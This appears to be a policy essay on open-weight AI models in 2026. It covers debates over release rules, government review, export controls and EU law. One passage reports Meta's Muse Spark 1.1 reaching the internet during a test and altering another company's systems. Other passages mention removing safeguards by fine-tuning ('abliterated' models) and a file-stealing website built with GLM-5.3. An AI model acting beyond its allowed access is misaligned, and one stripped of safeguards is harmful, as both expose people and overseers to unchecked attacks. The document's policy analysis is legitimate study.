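Critics of restraint say that users go to whichever developer is less careful. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, observes that most of the capable open models are Chinese and argues that the US government should make safer open models a national priority to avoid ceding the field to China.

A careful developer that withholds an open model may push users towards one with weaker protections. A similar case gives this some support: Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open model during its breach investigation.

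Hedlin's argument holds for ordinary users, who run a model roughly as they find it, but much less well for attackers. If two models have the same trained ceiling and an attacker can strip the safeguards from both, the careful developer's model is no safer in the attacker's hands. Concern about displacement is therefore a good reason to publish models that pass a release rule, but a poor reason to publish models that fail it.

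### The argument over open weights in 2026

In July 2026 a group of technology companies published a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports more than 70 signatories, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights* lists seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, and "over a hundred others". The counts may come from different versions of the list.

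The signatories accept that open models carry "real and distinct risks". They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that openness lets more people find and repair weaknesses. They oppose banning open models, but their position still allows a developer to hold back a particular model. OpenAI, for example, had compared gpt-oss with a danger threshold before releasing it.

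Anthropic did not sign. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, writes that the company has never called for a ban, and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the US has, and he considers it irrelevant whether that government publishes them. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight*, summarises what he wants instead:

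- controls on chip exports
- action against distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs
- mandatory safety testing

He also doubts the claim that openness makes safeguards easier to develop and thinks it at least as likely that "the opposite will be true".

Alexander finds the phrase about dangerous capabilities ambiguous. He writes that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking skills within a year, and that as far as he can tell, Amodei did not address what should happen then. Release rules also differ on what to do at that point, since almost everyone can support publishing a model that is not dangerous.

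In a cybersecurity plan that predates GLM-5.3, OpenAI wrote that AI with advanced cyber skills "almost certainly will" become available worldwide. On 17 August, after Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman warned that open models near the state of the art in hacking would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The two statements are compatible, but OpenAI did not explain in either one when a developer should withhold weights.

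*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm may exceed the threat. It cites the joint British and American test in which Kimi K3 never reached arbitrary code execution, the most severe outcome, on any of 41 ExploitBench tasks. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, reached it on an average of 20. But GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview on the same benchmark in Anthropic's tests.

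#### Waiting for harm

Alexander calls himself neutral on open weights. He expects them to prove unsustainable in the long run but would not spend political effort on a pre-emptive ban. He argues that governments react strongly once a harm has happened, and that AI-assisted hacking or bioterrorism would probably cause a smaller disaster before a very large one. He accepts the main counterargument, that AI might improve so fast, and bioterrorism might be so rare, that no smaller disaster comes first as a warning.

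Waiting until the first disaster to impose a ban is also risky because nobody can recall a dangerous model after its release. The ban would affect only later releases and people willing to obey it. Alexander is also reassured that outsiders can use an open model "but not improve upon it". He is probably right if he means that they can't build the next frontier model from it. But outsiders can improve open models, as Surge AI's training of Kimi K2.7 Code and Cursor's Composer 2 both show.

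The researcher Nathan Lambert has tried to test the warnings against events. A few weeks after Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights, he wrote that an accidental open release of Mythos in April would have left the world "more or less fine", because little seemed to have changed. He returned to the claim on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that people had named "Black October". He largely stands by it but is "nervous about it" and no longer thinks "fine" is quite the right word.

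Attackers take time to turn a new model into successful break-ins, so a month without visible harm is weak evidence that the model is safe. A rise in vulnerability disclosures is also weak evidence of harm, because it can mean that defenders are finding more flaws, and it doesn't show which model found them. Lambert describes an experiment in which Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. He notes that an attacker would still have to get people to visit the site.

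#### Interests on both sides

The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that the greater danger is government restrictions, which could hold back innovation and limit people's choices. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Papadatos, of SaferAI, considers this overstated. Defences spread well once built, but organisations have to install them, and many are slow to do so.

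Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute believes many of the closed labs' safety concerns are "very genuinely held", but he also sees a conflict of interest. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, he calls companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic "vulnerable" to cheaper rivals. Supporters of open models have interests too. Nvidia, which helped lead the campaign for these models, sells the chips they run on, and Hugging Face hosts them. A test that outsiders can repeat would be better evidence than either side's assurances.

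### What governments require or propose

No measure now in force makes a test after fine-tuning an explicit condition of publishing weights, although the EU's rules push developers towards one.

#### The American review

The Trump administration runs a voluntary safety review for advanced models but has published little about it. The review apparently excludes open-weight models, according to *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026). US government testers do examine open models, but after release, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2.

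MacCarthy thinks excluding open-weight models from review makes no sense, and his best example is from Meta. During a security test, a testing company's mistake let Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet, where it altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, which would apparently exempt the newer model from a review that Meta could be expected to undergo for version 1.1.

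Opponents reply that reviewing an open model is pointless because people can remove its safeguards in minutes. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove them from closed models, for instance by fine-tuning. This answer is incomplete because a closed provider keeps control of the service. A better answer is to review a version that has already lost its refusals and had further training, so that removing the safeguards later can't invalidate the result. Such versions are easy to find, since CBS News counted more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated".

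MacCarthy also wants the government to ban models that fail safety review. He accepts that the law can't easily reach facilities abroad, but argues that it can reach Hugging Face and the large cloud companies, which would make a banned model much harder to find and run. Determined attackers could still share files directly, so the ban's main benefit would be reducing casual misuse. He proposes making safety review a condition of access to the American market, partly to give the US leverage in talks with China.

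#### Export controls

On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers. The order worked immediately because one company controlled access.

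Nobody has such a switch for published weights, and Khawam argues that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are one candidate, and Amodei wants tighter controls on them. In the waiting model above, these controls would make each careless developer release less often but wouldn't change the number of careless developers. They would also raise the cost of further training. But an export licence concerns who receives a technology and doesn't require testing what further training could make a model do.

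#### Europe and the states

Since August 2025, the EU has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them (Mougan, Lahav and colleagues, 2026, *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*). The AI Act exempts some open models from other duties, but open models in the systemic-risk category must still be evaluated. The voluntary EU code also requires a safety margin. The obvious way to decide how large it should be is to train the model further, though a developer could also try to justify a margin from published results on similar models.

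The US has no enacted law specifically on open models, according to *We Shouldn’t Have One Definition To AI Open Source Models*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review. General AI laws can still apply to them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks but largely lets them choose their own tests. The vetoed SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring tests of modified versions.

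#### Amodei's proposal

Amodei's November proposal is the most demanding of the current ones. Government agencies or licensed testers would run mandatory tests covering both internal use and release to others. Authorities could block a model's training or deployment if its abilities passed set limits without safeguards improving to match. He argues for a law that covers everyone because one company breaking its voluntary promises is enough to put the public at risk.

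InfoCom's account of the tests does not mention fine-tuning. If the testers examined only the shipped version of an open-weight model, a weak agent that further training could make much more capable could pass. If they required safeguards that survive further training, almost no open model above the limit could pass, because no developer has reliable safeguards of that kind. Amodei could oppose a general ban on open weights and still support a rule that stops the release of the most capable open models.

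### Which rule holds up best

Each of the three rules loses a different benefit when other developers ignore it. Model C from the earlier example has a ceiling of 55%, above the 50% threshold, so its developer withholds it. Months later, a careless rival publishes an equally accessible model with a ceiling of 58%.

Under the threshold rule, the developer still withholds model C. Withholding it delayed attackers until the rival appeared, but after that it mostly leaves users with one less choice. The developer will therefore be under strong pressure to abandon the rule or raise T, which makes the threshold rule the hardest for one developer to keep alone. It is also the easiest to turn into law, since a fixed limit can be the same for every company, and its benefit increases the most if nearly everyone complies.

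Under the baseline rule, the developer can now publish model C, which scores 3 points below the rival's model. The rule adjusts to other developers' behaviour without anyone having to break it. The developer withholds a model only when releasing it would extend what is openly available, which is when withholding it gains time. But the least careful developer sets the baseline. If the rival had reached 70%, every company following the rule could have published up to 73%. Careful developers would then add little danger themselves but do nothing to limit the total.

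Under the staged-access rule, the developer of a model below T, such as model B, opens access in steps. A rival can cut the exclusive period short by releasing its own model, but it can't undo the repairs that defenders have already made. Those repairs help even if other companies don't follow the rule, and they also protect people against the rival's model.

Commey's formula for the value of a stage gives a rough estimate of how much careless developers could weaken a release rule. If they doubled the paper's illustrative rate at which attackers find substitutes, from 0.95 to 1.9 a year, the chance that a one-year stage protects defenders in time would fall from about 70% to about 56%. For a two-week stage, the chance would stay near 9% because it was already low.

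Staged access therefore seems to be the best rule when only some developers comply, provided that the stage lasts long enough for defenders to use it and the developer has a real lead. A developer without a lead gives defenders little that they can't already get from an open model, so the baseline rule suits that case better. Neither rule removes the need for a cap on models so dangerous that even a few months' delay is worthwhile.
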